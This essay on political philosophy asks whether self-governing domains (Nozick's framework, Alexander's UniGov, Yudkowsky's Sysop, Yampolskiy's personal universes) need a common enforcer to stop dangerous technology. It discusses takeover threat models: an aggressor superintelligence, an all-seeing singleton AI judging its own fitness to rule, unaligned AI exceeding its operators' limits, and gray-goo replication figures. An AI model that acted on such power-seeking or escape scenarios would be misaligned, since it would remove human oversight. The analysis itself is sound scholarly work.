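# Dangerous technology inside self-governing domains, and whether a common enforcer is needed

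## Protected domains and the danger of what is built inside them

A protected domain is a territory, a stock of resources or a simulated world whose owner or community sets its own rules, free from outside interference. Political thinkers have argued since at least the nineteenth century that communities with very different laws should be left to live by them. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to a future with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might be able to give each person or group a world to their own taste. The proposals range from religious communes to private simulated universes, but all of them have many self-governing communities under a few common rules. A convenient name for any of them is "archipelago design", after Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), in which like-minded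 groups sail off to settle islands of their own.

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek used the term "protected domain" for the range of matters a person may decide without asking anyone. In his view, the law that judges develop case by case consists of prohibitions that mark off the domain of each person "or organized group of persons". Archipelago designs extend the idea to a whole way of life, with its own laws and often its own land.

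### Why people who disagree might accept domains

The main attraction of self-governing domains is that nobody has to settle whose values are right. Alexander's example is religious freedom. Catholics and Protestants could have argued forever about which church was correct, but toleration let them live side by side without settling the question. He wants to extend this to whole communities. People who want a strict religious society could found one, and people who want sexual freedom could found another, without either group having to win an election against the other first.

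The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) gave the idea its best-known defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks the reader to imagine Moses, Picasso, Gandhi, Emma Goldman and the baseball player Yogi Berra all living in any one utopia ever described in detail. He finds it incredible that a single society could be best for all of them, and he is content with either of two explanations. Each person may have an objectively best life, but these lives may differ so much that no one kind of community suits them all. Or many very different lives may tie for best. People who believe in objective truths about the good life can therefore accept domains, even if they don't think those truths leave most of the choice open.

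Nozick argues that even if both explanations are wrong and one kind of society is best for everybody, nobody knows enough to design it in advance. He thinks it is better to let people try many kinds and abandon the ones that fail. He concludes that utopia is a "framework for utopias", in which people may pursue their own vision of the good life but may not impose it on others. Communities inside the framework need not share his libertarian politics. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the example of a commune or kibbutz existing alongside a community with private property.

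The framework looks neutral because of how it measures success. The philosopher Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick counts a community as utopian if its members would not rather belong to any other community that they think could last. The theory needs no account of the good life because it relies on the members' own standards. Nozick also wanted to get from utopia to a minimal state (one that does little beyond protecting people from force and theft), but Bader doubts that he can. He examines three arguments for that step and finds all three inadequate. The framework's appeal to people who disagree about the good life does not depend on those arguments.

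Protected domains have also been proposed in the AI literature. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) splits the problem of aligning AI with human values into three tasks: learning what each person values, merging those values into something acceptable to all, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks merging is the hardest task and quite possibly cannot be done without sacrificing somebody's interests. He proposes skipping it by giving each person a simulated universe, run by a superintelligent AI that adjusts it to that person's values.

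### What domains still need from outside

Even early versions of non-interference had conditions. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill uses the Mormons as a test case. They had withdrawn to a remote desert and practised polygamy there. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he thought outsiders had no right to suppress it by force, provided that the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied with their ways.

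Mill's second condition is what later writers call an exit right, a person's right to leave a domain. It protects people from their own community. The first condition, against aggression, protects everyone else. But a community can ruin its neighbours without attacking them, so here the condition has to cover spillover more broadly, meaning any effect of activity in one domain on people in another who did not agree to it. Alexander gives the example of a community whose carbon emissions warm the climate for everybody.

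A real archipelago differs from the ideal one in having spillovers between communities. Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which people create whole worlds by imagining them, and one community affects another only by drawing away some of its members. He concedes that actual communities "impinge upon one another", so they need self-defence and a way to settle disputes. He therefore allows for a central authority that would prevent communities from invading each other, adjudicate conflicts they cannot resolve peacefully, and enforce the right to leave.

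Such an authority is a guardian, an agent (a human institution or an AI) that enforces rules between domains and can overpower any one of them. Archipelago designs differ considerably in how much they let the guardian do. To do the tasks on Nozick's list, though, the guardian could mostly leave the inside of a domain alone. It would act when one domain's army attacked another or when someone who wanted to leave a domain could not.

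### The mining machines

Suppose one domain has rich ore and few people to dig it. Its engineers build a machine that mines the ore, smelts it and uses some of the metal to assemble another machine like itself. This is a self-replicating system, a machine or organism that makes working copies of itself from materials around it. If every machine makes one copy a month, a single machine becomes about a thousand in ten months and about a million in twenty. The community grows rich. A buried cable runs around the ore field, and any machine that reaches the cable turns back.

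The domain next door has no cable to stop the machines, so any machine that gets there keeps digging and copying itself, whether the metal comes from a hillside or a water main. A flood might have broken the cable, a thief might have carried one machine off in a truck, or the community might have sent a few across on purpose after a quarrel with its neighbours. The neighbours face much the same machines in each case. Such technology is called dual use because it serves both peaceful and destructive ends, and it can be used as a weapon even if its engineers did not design it as one.

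The example is invented, but Stone describes a similar danger in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*. Among the four threats to a civilisation spread over many star systems that most worry Stone is an armed, self-replicating spacecraft carrying a hostile superintelligence. Stone thinks it might be fairly easy to repel, unless somebody releases it into uninhabited space, where it can multiply before it meets anyone. The mining machines could do the same if there is unclaimed land between the domains.

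Others could act against the machines at three different moments.

*During development*, the machines exist only as plans, prototypes or a working fleet inside the ore field, and they have harmed nobody outside. They are still doing what the community built them for, and there may be little to see except a successful mine. Anyone who wants to stop them at this stage has to enter the domain or compel its people to stop.

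*At release*, the first machine crosses the boundary. Outsiders can now point to a specific event, and they may have only one machine to destroy. But somebody has to be watching that stretch of the boundary and recognise the machine in time.

When a machine reaches another domain, the people there can fight it on their own ground, and nobody could accuse them of interfering in a neighbour's affairs. They may face only one machine if it came straight across, but they may face a thousand if it first spent ten months copying itself on unclaimed land.

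Border defence means stopping a harmful thing as it leaves one domain or reaches another. Prevention means stopping it inside the domain where people are developing it, before it harms anyone outside. Stone's post contains an example of each. For border defence, fields of debris around star systems would wreck anything approaching at close to the speed of light. For prevention, monitoring built into every civilisation's infrastructure would draw attention to an attempt to make something catastrophic long before construction starts.

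Border defence leaves the original promise intact, because the community may build whatever it likes as long as what it builds stays inside the domain. Under prevention, outsiders overrule the community on some subjects, even about what it does on its own land.

A simulated world also has a border, though a less visible one, between the simulation and the hardware underneath. Yampolskiy admits that some inhabitants might try to hack other people's universes or even the physical world that supports them all, and he leaves the system's security to future work. He does quote another writer's suggestion that a "singleton" could look after the hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy.

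### Why religion and drug laws are easier

Most of the disagreements for which people invented protected domains are very different from the case of the mining machines. Suppose a domain establishes a church and makes attendance compulsory. Outsiders lose nothing by waiting while its legislature debates the law. If the domain later sends out missionaries, people elsewhere can decline to listen to their arguments. In Alexander's version, each community decides how much contact it has with outside ideas. Citizens who find the new law intolerable can use their exit right.

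Drug laws are a slightly closer comparison, because a drug that is legal in one domain can turn up in the next. The neighbours may have to search parcels, and they will miss some. But drugs, unlike the machines, do not copy themselves, so the harm stays roughly in proportion to what gets through, and neighbours who misjudge the problem this year can search harder next year. A single failure to stop the machines at the border could cause harm that the neighbours cannot correct later.

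Non-interference still allows some harm. Mill thought that polygamy chained one half of the Mormon community, and a child born into a harsh domain did not choose it. The exit right exists to limit these harms to insiders, but it does not protect the people next door to the mining domain. They do not live under its laws, so the only place they could leave is their own home, and even then the machines might follow.

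Outsiders can also exaggerate a spillover. Mill quotes the secretary of a temperance society who claimed that the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights" by breeding disorder and surrounding him with dangers. Mill replied that on this theory everybody could demand that everybody else behave perfectly. Alexander similarly worries that counting indirect harms, such as damage to the moral fabric of society, would restart all the old quarrels about how other people should live. The mining machines are a useful example because people of any faith or politics can agree, without a theory of moral fabric, that a neighbour's machine should not consume the water main.

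### The argument for a guardian that looks inside

The machines represent a wider class of things that a free domain might build, including weapons, engineered organisms and unaligned AI. An unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers or other affected people did not intend and would reject. The case for giving a guardian power over what happens inside domains has six premises.

1. Some technologies can harm outsiders despite a border. For at least some of the things a domain could build, border defence will not be good enough.
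2. Among many free domains, some domain will probably release one. It may do so by accident or on purpose, and it takes only one.
3. Nothing short of a common enforcer prevents this reliably. Treaties, threats of retaliation and each domain's own defences may help, but they leave too much risk.
4. The enforcer must see inside domains. It therefore needs an inspection right, the authority to observe a domain's activities without the domain's consent on each occasion.
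5. The enforcer must judge which risks to forbid. It has to decide, for instance, whether the mine may operate, and on what terms.
6. The enforcer must be stronger than any domain. Otherwise a domain that disliked the decision could simply refuse.

If all six are true, an archipelago meant to last needs a guardian that practises prevention, and no domain in it is free from outside interference in quite the sense originally intended.

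The first three premises are meant to show that an enforcer is necessary, and the other three describe the powers it would need. Someone could accept an enforcer and still resist the fourth premise, because an enforcer limited to border defence would mostly have to watch the borders, while prevention would require it to monitor what is built inside the domains. The third premise is the broadest, since it rules out every alternative to an enforcer, and whether it holds depends heavily on how much risk "reliably" allows.

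Stone argues similarly that catastrophe becomes inevitable for a civilisation spread across the stars when many powerful actors in space have independent values. One remedy Stone considers is an enforcer with more resources than anyone else, which monitors communications and eliminates actors that grow past a set limit. Stone is uncomfortable with this remedy and sees it as in deep tension with free will. Stone puts the chance that the dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

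The fifth premise is the awkward one for people who came to domains because they disagree. Everyone in the archipelago may want protection from the machines, but they may not agree on how small a chance of escape is acceptable, or on how much wealth the mining community should give up to reduce that chance. Under the fifth premise, the guardian would have to answer both questions for all of them.

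## What each design lets its central authority do

Some archipelago designs already assume a powerful guardian, so adding one would be new only to the others. Nozick's framework for utopia and Alexander's Archipelago both include a central authority that can use force against communities. So does the "Sysop Scenario" that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) sketched in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for a world with superintelligence. (A sysop is a system operator, the person who runs a shared computer.) Yampolskiy's personal universes depend on a similar authority, though he says little about it. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) comes closest to rejecting one in *The Liberal Archipelago*, where he pictures a society of many associations that no single authority controls.

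The authorities also have different jobs. Only the Sysop has the explicit task of stopping people from making dangerous things inside their own domain.

| Design | Who enforces | Against what | With what force | Can the enforcer enter a domain? | Dangerous research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia | A central authority of no fixed form | Invasion, seizure, unsettled disputes, blocked exit | Enough for these tasks, otherwise unspecified | Yes, at least to enforce the right to leave | Not among the authority's tasks |
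| Archipelago | UniGov, a united government | War, pollution, unwanted media, blocked exit, mistreatment of children, tax avoidance by moving | A common military | Yes, through embassies, teachers and child-rearing laws | No mention; carbon emissions are the nearest case |
| Sysop Scenario | A superintelligent AI | Aggression and the abuse of any sentient being | Control over matter and computers everywhere | It is always present | Yes; a hostile AI is a main reason for having a Sysop |
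| Personal universes | A superintelligent AI that runs the physical world | Sabotage and conflicts over resources | Unspecified | It runs the hardware under every domain | Hacking and sabotage, but not research |
| Liberal archipelago | No single controlling authority | Not applicable | Each community's own | There is no common enforcer to do so | Left to the neighbours, by implication |

### The authority Nozick leaves unfinished

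In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick wonders what role, "if any", a central authority would play, and then has it keep the peace between communities and protect the right to leave. He doesn't say how much force this would take, only that the authority must be powerful enough for its tasks. He acknowledges that controlling such a powerful authority is a difficult and important problem, but sets it aside because he has nothing special to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances.

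So Nozick does assume a guardian. An authority that must stop any community from conquering another has to be able to defeat the strongest of them, alone or with help from the rest. He doesn't want to fix its form permanently. In a footnote, he suggests that different parts of a country could try slightly different frameworks and adjust them as they see how the others work out, although some common framework would remain.

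He equates the framework with the minimal state, which may not take from one community to give to another or forbid an activity for people's own good. A community may redistribute among its own members and forbid them activities for their own good.

Even this modest authority has to look inside communities, because people will dispute the right to leave. One member may have trained as a doctor at the community's expense after promising to practise there. Another may be abandoning a family. A third may have committed a crime the community wants to punish. Nozick raises such cases and says only that the principles will be complicated. Whoever enforces the right to leave will have to decide these cases, and so will have to judge the community's contracts, family obligations and criminal law.

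Children pose an even harder problem. Nozick thinks they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but their parents may think it important that they never hear of a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He doesn't resolve that conflict either.

Nozick does not list controlling dangerous research among the authority's tasks. He is concerned with deliberate conquest. He expects opposition from "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern of life, and the authority exists partly to stop them. The owners of the mining machines don't want to impose anything on anyone. If a flood breaks their cable, the neighbours lose their water main even though no community has invaded another.

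One could perhaps extend Nozick's theory to cover the machines. He discusses risky acts at length earlier in the book, and in the chapter on utopia he says that communities may have any character "compatible with the operation of the framework". A fleet of machines that could destroy the other communities is arguably incompatible with it. Nozick forbids the wider society to exclude a community on paternalistic grounds, meaning for the good of its own members, but that rule would not block a ban on the machines, which would protect other people. But almost any serious risk might count as incompatible, and Nozick gives no test for deciding which ones do.

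### UniGov, power by power

Alexander tells his version as a story in which a wizard hands out maps of the islands and free ships to reach them. The wizard does not want to rule the settlers, but he foresees problems and deals with them by setting up a united government, UniGov, and adding to its powers.

The UniGov essay reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged gives UniGov six powers, only one of which concerns the right of exit. But a commentator, unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, describes UniGov's mandate as very narrow, limited to making sure that every society respects that right.

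UniGov begins with a ban on war. The wizard could strike down warmongers himself, but he thinks it more natural for the communities to do it together. Each contributes to a common military, whose only job is to defeat anyone who tries to invade another community. The military acts at the borders, and a peaceful community would hardly notice it apart from having to contribute.

UniGov also handles externalities, or spillovers between communities. It orders communities to stop emitting carbon when the warming threatens to destroy others, and it sends the military if they refuse. This gives the military a second job, although Alexander gave it only one in the previous paragraph. The warming crosses borders, but the power stations are on the communities' own land, so UniGov is also regulating what communities burn within their own borders.

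The wizard then bans what Alexander calls memetic contamination. Nobody may broadcast media that objectify women into a community that doesn't want them, or import televisions into one that wants to live without modern technology. Alexander adds this power so that communities can keep their character despite louder or richer neighbours. The ban restricts only what outsiders send in, not the community's own conduct.

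UniGov can act inside communities to protect free movement. Alexander imagines a community founded by conservative Christians, where one couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk to a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket out, and fly the next day to a community that suits her. If anyone tries to keep her from the embassy or threatens her family, UniGov, in Alexander's joking phrase, "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander wants the penalty to be terrifying because a community could easily make the right to leave worthless through quiet pressure.

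He doesn't think an embassy is enough for children, because an abused child may be too young to know that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray the family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. It also requires every child to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. This is the most intrusive of the six powers, and it conflicts with the ban on unwanted media, since a community that may keep out every television programme in the archipelago must still admit the teacher.

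UniGov's power to tax people who move has a narrower purpose. Suppose one community pays for excellent schools through heavy taxes. Parents could move in while their children are young and leave once the children finish school. Alexander suggests that UniGov could charge such people higher taxes in their new homes and pass the money to the community they left. He sees that this could be unjust, since a woman who had fled a community that oppressed her would be paying to support it. In that case UniGov might keep the money, and the tax would only discourage people from moving in and out as these parents do.

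Of the six rules, those on war and media govern how communities treat one another, while the other four apply inside a community or to people who have left one. Alexander limits carbon to protect outsiders, protects movement and children for the sake of people inside, and taxes movers so that communities can afford to offer something expensive. Later in the essay, when discussing how separatist communities might live alongside others, he adds taxes that redistribute wealth from richer communities to poorer ones and asks for a "strong central government" to punish any community that tries to hurt another.

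Alexander nevertheless says that UniGov does very little, and he calls it a perfect night-watchman, or minimal, state. He makes large exceptions for children and taxes, and the power stations could count as another. Nozick's minimal state could not redistribute wealth between communities.

The essay never mentions weapons research. It would most naturally fall under UniGov's power over externalities, because Alexander justifies that power by a threat of destruction and UniGov can act before the destruction happens. But carbon is unusually easy to police, because the gas leaves the community on its own, outsiders can measure it in the air, and the damage builds up slowly enough for UniGov to issue an order, wait for an answer and then send troops. A laboratory working on a pathogen might release nothing for years and then release the pathogen in a single afternoon. To act in time, UniGov would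 have to know what was happening inside the building. It already has embassy staff and teachers in every community, but some of them would have to take on the very different job of monitoring laboratories.

An anonymous upload to the website Diffchecker compares two versions of the essay, and one of them, which may be an earlier draft, gives a different answer. In it, Alexander describes an online game he ran around the same idea. Its players had wanted to simulate both medieval kingdoms and civilisations with starships, but nobody could explain why the starships had not conquered the knights. Each tribe that joined Archipelago therefore named the level of technology it thought best for human flourishing, and the world government enclosed the tribe's land in a field that kept its technology at exactly that level.

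The upload's origin is uncertain, so it is weak evidence of what Alexander once thought, but the field is still instructive as a design. If a community had chosen a low enough level, the field would stop the mining machines before anyone built them, without inspectors. A community that had chosen starships would still be dangerous. The published essay has no such field, and the wizard's islands may develop whatever they like.

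Alexander also makes UniGov popular. In what he calls his fantasy, Christians and capitalists are both proud of the government that lets them stay different, and most people are happy to pay its taxes. That helps explain how it can have an embassy everywhere without constant resentment. It might lose some of that goodwill if it tried to prevent a possible accident by closing the mine that had made a community rich.

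### Guardians that run the machinery underneath

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the guardian is part of the physical environment. He starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software minds living in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of citizens or more. Yudkowsky thinks Egan doesn't explain why all these societies would become peaceful just because everyone is free, immortal and rich.

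Yudkowsky has two worries, and the first is that one of the AIs might be an aggressor. Suppose that each new superintelligent AI becomes the operating system of its own polis, and people can live under whichever one they like. Most of these AIs are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one turns out to be an aggressor, which Yudkowsky compares to turning over a deck of cards until the ace of spades appears. Even if the existing superintelligences can defend their own people perfectly, the aggressor swallows everyone else in the Solar System.

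His other worry, which he thinks is even worse morally, is about perfect defences. The rulers of one polis might create countless conscious beings in order to torture them, and if no weapon could break the polis's defences, nobody outside could ever stop it. He calls this the "hell polis" problem. He doesn't claim to know whether attack or defence would win at the limits of technology, but he sees a disaster either way.

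His remedy is a single operating system for the Solar System, and later for all of human space. Communities might still run their own systems on top of it, which he calls "Sysop skins", although he doubts the real future would be so familiar. If anyone in such a community tried to create and abuse a conscious being, the underlying system would intervene.

The Sysop enforces rules by refusing to carry out forbidden actions, so it needs no army like UniGov's. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who dislikes interference can do anything he wants with the matter he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error, as if he had typed a bad command. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he offers it to show that a guardian could be all-powerful without being a nuisance.

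The laser example suggests why such a guardian might leave people more freedom than a weaker one could. A government that sees little of what happens in a domain has to forbid dangerous work early, while the machines are still being designed, because it may not get another chance. The Sysop sees every step and can act at once, so it can wait until somebody takes the last step. The mining community could keep its machines, and the Sysop would block only a movement that carried one past the cable. But the community would give up its privacy in exchange, since the guardian could see everything on its land.

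People who wanted to remain biological humans on Earth could not escape the Sysop either. Yudkowsky expects it to keep a presence there, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", so that nobody starts a hell polis, absorbs the other inhabitants or creates an AI to torment on a home computer. Preventing the last of these goes well beyond stopping spillovers, because torturing an AI in a locked room harms nobody outside it. A person could want protection from hostile superintelligences without wanting the guardian to police cruelty, though it is hard to see how a guardian watching for hostile superintelligences could avoid seeing cruelty too.

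Yudkowsky's guardian might even have to regulate reproduction. If people could copy themselves as fast as computers allow, and society divided the Solar System afresh each time, everyone could be destitute within seconds. He suggests dividing the available mass among the six billion people then alive and tracking property rights from there. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. He offers this rule only to show that the problem can be solved, and he allows that resources might be so plentiful that no rule is needed. Still, religious communities disagree about how many descendants a person may have, and a common rule would settle the question for all of them.

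He wants a Sysop for practical reasons, not as a moral principle, and would no longer have a reason to want one if somebody showed that neither of his two problems was real or that a Sysop would not help. He expects that the decision would fall to the first AI that was both well-intentioned and well beyond human intelligence, and that its programmers would have no say in it. He also lists claims that would favour many independent civilisations, including that nobody can be trusted with so much power and that it is unsafe to depend entirely on one system. He regards these as factual claims that the AI could investigate. People who want domains because they don't trust a central power may find this the hardest part to accept, since the AI would be investigating its own fitness to rule.

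Some accounts of the Sysop sound harsher than others. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection of a talk Yudkowsky gave to five people around 2001, describes an AI with absolute control. The same post notes that he now urges a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so the Sysop is hardly his current advice. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written after the original scenario, he imagined that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and finally vanish when nobody needed it any more. A guardian that vanishes would be much less of a threat to domains, but it could only leave safely if no domain could ever again build something dangerous.

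Yampolskiy's personal universes need a guardian of much the same kind. He mentions a superintelligence that would act as the "operating system" for the physical world and share out resources among the simulated ones, but only in a list of concerns that need more study. He gives it no constitution or limits. Daniel Faggella, whom he quotes on the need for a singleton, would have it "eliminate competition or danger in the physical world". Yampolskiy neither adopts this very broad mandate nor proposes a narrower one.

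A person inside one of Yampolskiy's universes may be a king, a slave or a villain. This would raise the hell polis problem if the other inhabitants could suffer. Yampolskiy describes a simulated world where they are philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but have no experiences. A tyrant who ruled only zombies would harm nobody, but somebody would have to verify that they were zombies. Two or more real people may also share a universe, and Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option. Somebody outside has to provide it, especially when one partner wants to leave and the other has asked for a universe that nobody can leave.

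He hopes that what happens in a personal universe will stay there, but he also expects the choices people make in their universes to be a "goldmine of valuable data" for assessing them and for improving AI. Collecting that data requires recording what people do in private. An AI that adjusts a whole world to one person's wishes must follow that person closely anyway. Unlike UniGov, the authority here would not need to enter the domain from outside, because it or its subsystems would be running the domain from the start. It could therefore inspect the domain whether or not anyone had given it the right to.

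The central authority might still be too weak. Yampolskiy advises against letting universes compete and evolve, because their superintelligent managers could become adversaries, and he fears that even the superintelligence in charge of the physical world would be unable to resolve the conflict. This matters for a design built on separation, because each universe comes with an AI that might be as powerful as the one in charge of the physical world. The only protection he offers is his advice not to set them against each other.

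### Kukathas's objection to Nozick's state

In his chapter *E pluribus plurum*, Kukathas (2012) argues that Nozick gave his framework too much of a state. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* summarises his objection as the claim that the minimal state will ruin the utopian framework it is supposed to protect. Kukathas does not dispute Nozick's claim that a state could grow out of anarchy without violating anybody's rights, but a state that began this way could still ruin the framework later.

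In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas sees two tendencies in the liberal state. One is to pursue collective purposes and establish some degree of social unity, and the other is to offer "only the framework" within which people pursue their own ends separately. If both tendencies are at work in any real state, an authority that starts out as a bare framework may not remain one, because someone will eventually propose a good use for its army and treasury.

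UniGov shows how easily a sympathetic designer can justify giving an existing enforcer more powers, although Alexander did not intend it as an illustration of this. It starts with a military that has a single job, and within a few paragraphs it also limits carbon emissions, runs embassies, teaches children and taxes people who move house. Alexander chose each of these powers deliberately and for a decent reason, so the essay is not evidence that governments expand on their own.

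Kukathas's objection allows only a partial response to a domain that builds a weapon. Communities without a common state could still arm themselves, form alliances, refuse to trade with a dangerous neighbour and fight back together if it attacked. Independent countries have dealt with one another in roughly this way for centuries, and it may be good enough against tanks and artillery.

The answer is weakest during development. The weapon-makers are an association like any other, and their members may all want the weapon. People who object can leave, and if enough engineers do so, the project may fail. But those who leave are the people most likely to have argued against it, so those who stay will be more united. If there is no authority above the communities, nobody outside has any standing to enter the laboratory. Neighbours who entered anyway would be invading on their own guess about what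 was inside.

Kukathas could make an exception for a body that only stopped such weapons, but this would be hard to reconcile with his case against Nozick. A body able to search laboratories and overpower their owners would be more intrusive than a state that mostly prevents invasions, so anyone who expects such a state to spoil the framework has more reason to fear this body. Someone who shares his objection and rejects the exception can still advise the mining domain's neighbours to dig a trench, bury a cable of their own and keep watch. Whether that would protect them depends on what a single machine could do after getting across.

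## Technologies that can harm outsiders despite a border

A trench, a cable and a watchman may be enough against a mining machine that crawls along the ground and copies itself once a month. They would be useless against a germ inside a traveller or a program that arrives over a network. One clear example of a technology that such defences can't stop is enough to make premise 1 of the argument for a guardian true. But it also matters which technologies these are, because a guardian would search very different places for missiles than for software.

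### What decides whether a border is enough

Five properties of a technology largely settle whether other domains can safely wait for it at the border.

- *Reach* is how far from its home domain the thing can do harm, and by what routes.
- *Speed* counts only in comparison with the time others need to notice the thing, agree on a response and carry it out. An epidemic that takes three months is fast if the vaccine takes a year.
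- *Growth after release* means that the thing increases without anyone adding to it. The amount that first got out is then a poor guide to the eventual harm.
- *Warning* is whatever outsiders can observe before release without entering the domain.
- *Defence* is whether anybody has a means of stopping the thing once it is out, supposing they had enough time to use it.

The right defence also depends on how the technology gets out. In a deliberate attack, people send it, and they can choose a time when nobody is watching the border. In an accident, something breaks, like the mining community's cable in a flood. In a loss of control, the system works and nobody sends it anywhere, but it exceeds its operators' limits because doing so serves the goal it is pursuing. A defence against accidents can assume that nothing is searching for gaps in it. That assumption fails against an attacker, and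 it may fail against a capable AI that nobody is directing.

| Technology | Reach | Speed against response | Growth after release | Warning | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Anywhere a missile can land | Minutes to an hour, too fast for debate | None | Good, because the facilities are large | Partial, against small attacks |
| Engineered pathogens | Wherever people travel | Weeks, often faster than a new vaccine | Yes | Poor, because a laboratory can be small | Partial: quarantine, treatment, vaccines |
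| Self-replicating machines | Wherever they find materials and energy | Depends on the time per copy | Yes, until something runs out | Disputed | Only proposals so far |
| Unaligned AI | Wherever networks go | Hours or days, when people may take weeks to notice | Possible, by copying | Poor, and its own makers may miss it | Partial, and untested against far more capable systems |
| Vacuum decay, if possible | Everything in its path | The speed of light | Yes | Unknown before it starts, none afterwards | None known |

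### Nuclear weapons and pathogens

Nuclear weapons already make premise 1 true for deliberate attacks. Jordan Stone (2025) points out in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that countries took thousands of years to create and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within the next hour. Interceptors might stop a few missiles, but no country has shown that it could stop hundreds. Neighbours would have no more time to respond to a mistaken launch than to an attack.

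On the other hand, nuclear weapons don't replicate themselves, and outsiders can see much of the work that goes into them. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann observe in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the objects inspectors must look for are relatively large and easy to verify, sometimes from satellites. The neighbours of a domain with a nuclear programme would probably have years of warning before it had a weapon to launch.

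Peterson and colleagues think that preventing a biological attack by a few people in a small laboratory would take monitoring on the scale of a pervasive surveillance state. They add that the illegal drug trade survives current government surveillance, so a secret laboratory presumably could too.

Border defence is also hard because an infected traveller may feel well. Still, each round of infection takes days, and closing a border early can allow more time for treatments and vaccines. In the first weeks the neighbours could not easily tell a laboratory leak from an attack, although simultaneous outbreaks in several cities would suggest an attack. Loss of control in the sense used here doesn't arise, because a pathogen has no goals.

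### Machines that copy themselves

The engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gave the classic warning about self-replicating machines. He imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, that could spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field came to call this the gray goo problem. Drexler worried about weapons, but he also thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause such a disaster.

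A border is hard to defend against machines that multiply, because a small escape soon becomes a large one. If one gram of them escapes and doubles in mass every day, it will weigh about a kilogram after 10 days, a tonne after 20, 1,000 tonnes after 30 and a billion tonnes after 50.

Now suppose the defenders could destroy 1,000 tonnes but no more. They have thirty days from the escape, but they can use only the days that remain once they have noticed. If they notice at one tonne, they have ten days left, and if they notice at 100 tonnes, they have a little over three. In general, with a doubling time *d*, defenders who notice a mass *m* and can destroy at most a mass *C* have

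*d* × log₂(*C*/*m*)

before it is too much for them.

Because the time defenders have to act grows only with the logarithm of their strength, a force a thousand times stronger, able to destroy a million tonnes, gains just ten more days. Destroying most of the machines also gains little time. If the defenders destroy 99.9% of them on day 30, about a tonne survives, and by day 40 there are 1,000 tonnes again.

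Changing the doubling time, by contrast, changes the total time in proportion. The mining machines double once a month, so ten doublings take ten months, which is long enough for two governments to resolve a dispute and send a joint expedition. If a machine could copy itself in 100 seconds, ten doublings would take less than seventeen minutes.

That last figure comes from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), in which Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated how fast microscopic machines could consume all living things. He gave 100 seconds as a plausible minimum time for a machine to build a copy of itself from individual molecules. At that rate, one machine and its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours if nothing slowed them down, though most of the paper is about what would.

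Distance limits how fast machines drifting on the wind could spread. They travel at perhaps 10 metres a second, so they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single place. An attack could spread faster than an accident, which normally starts in one place. Freitas calculates that a release at 100 evenly spaced sites would shorten the month to three days.

Crowding also limits growth. If only the machines at the edge of a patch can reach the resources they need to replicate, the patch spreads outwards at a steady pace instead of doubling. Between day 30 and day 60, its area grows to four times its size, while a population that doubles every day grows to about a billion times its size.

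The machines might also run short of materials. The designs Freitas considered contain a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things do, so waiting to collect enough could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Ordinary rock holds plenty of some elements but almost no usable energy, so a mining machine that ran on its owners' grid would stop soon after crossing the border, even without a trench to block it.

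Freitas thinks heat is the most restrictive limit on how fast the machines could multiply. He assumes that making a kilogram of new machines releases about 100 megajoules of waste heat. A population that grew too fast would boil the water and burn the plants it was feeding on. One that grew slowly enough to keep global warming to about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate instruments would detect immediately, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, so the authorities would detect them sooner.

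These limits are more reassuring for the planet than for a neighbouring domain. By the same figures, the gram that doubles daily would grow to a billion tonnes by day 50 and would have consumed the plant life of an area about the size of Spain. It would still give off less than half of one per cent of the heat the Earth receives from the sun, so global warming would hardly have begun to slow it.

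Early warning is also less certain than Freitas suggests. He concludes that vigilant monitoring would provide it in every scenario he examined. In one scenario, the machines are on the sea floor, and he thinks instruments could detect them once they gave off about two trillion watts of heat worldwide. Machines that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would reach that level at a total mass of about 20,000 tonnes. But slower machines give off less heat for their weight, so a population that doubled daily would not reach it until it weighed about 1.7 million tonnes. The escaped gram would grow to that mass on day 41, only nine days before it reached a billion tonnes.

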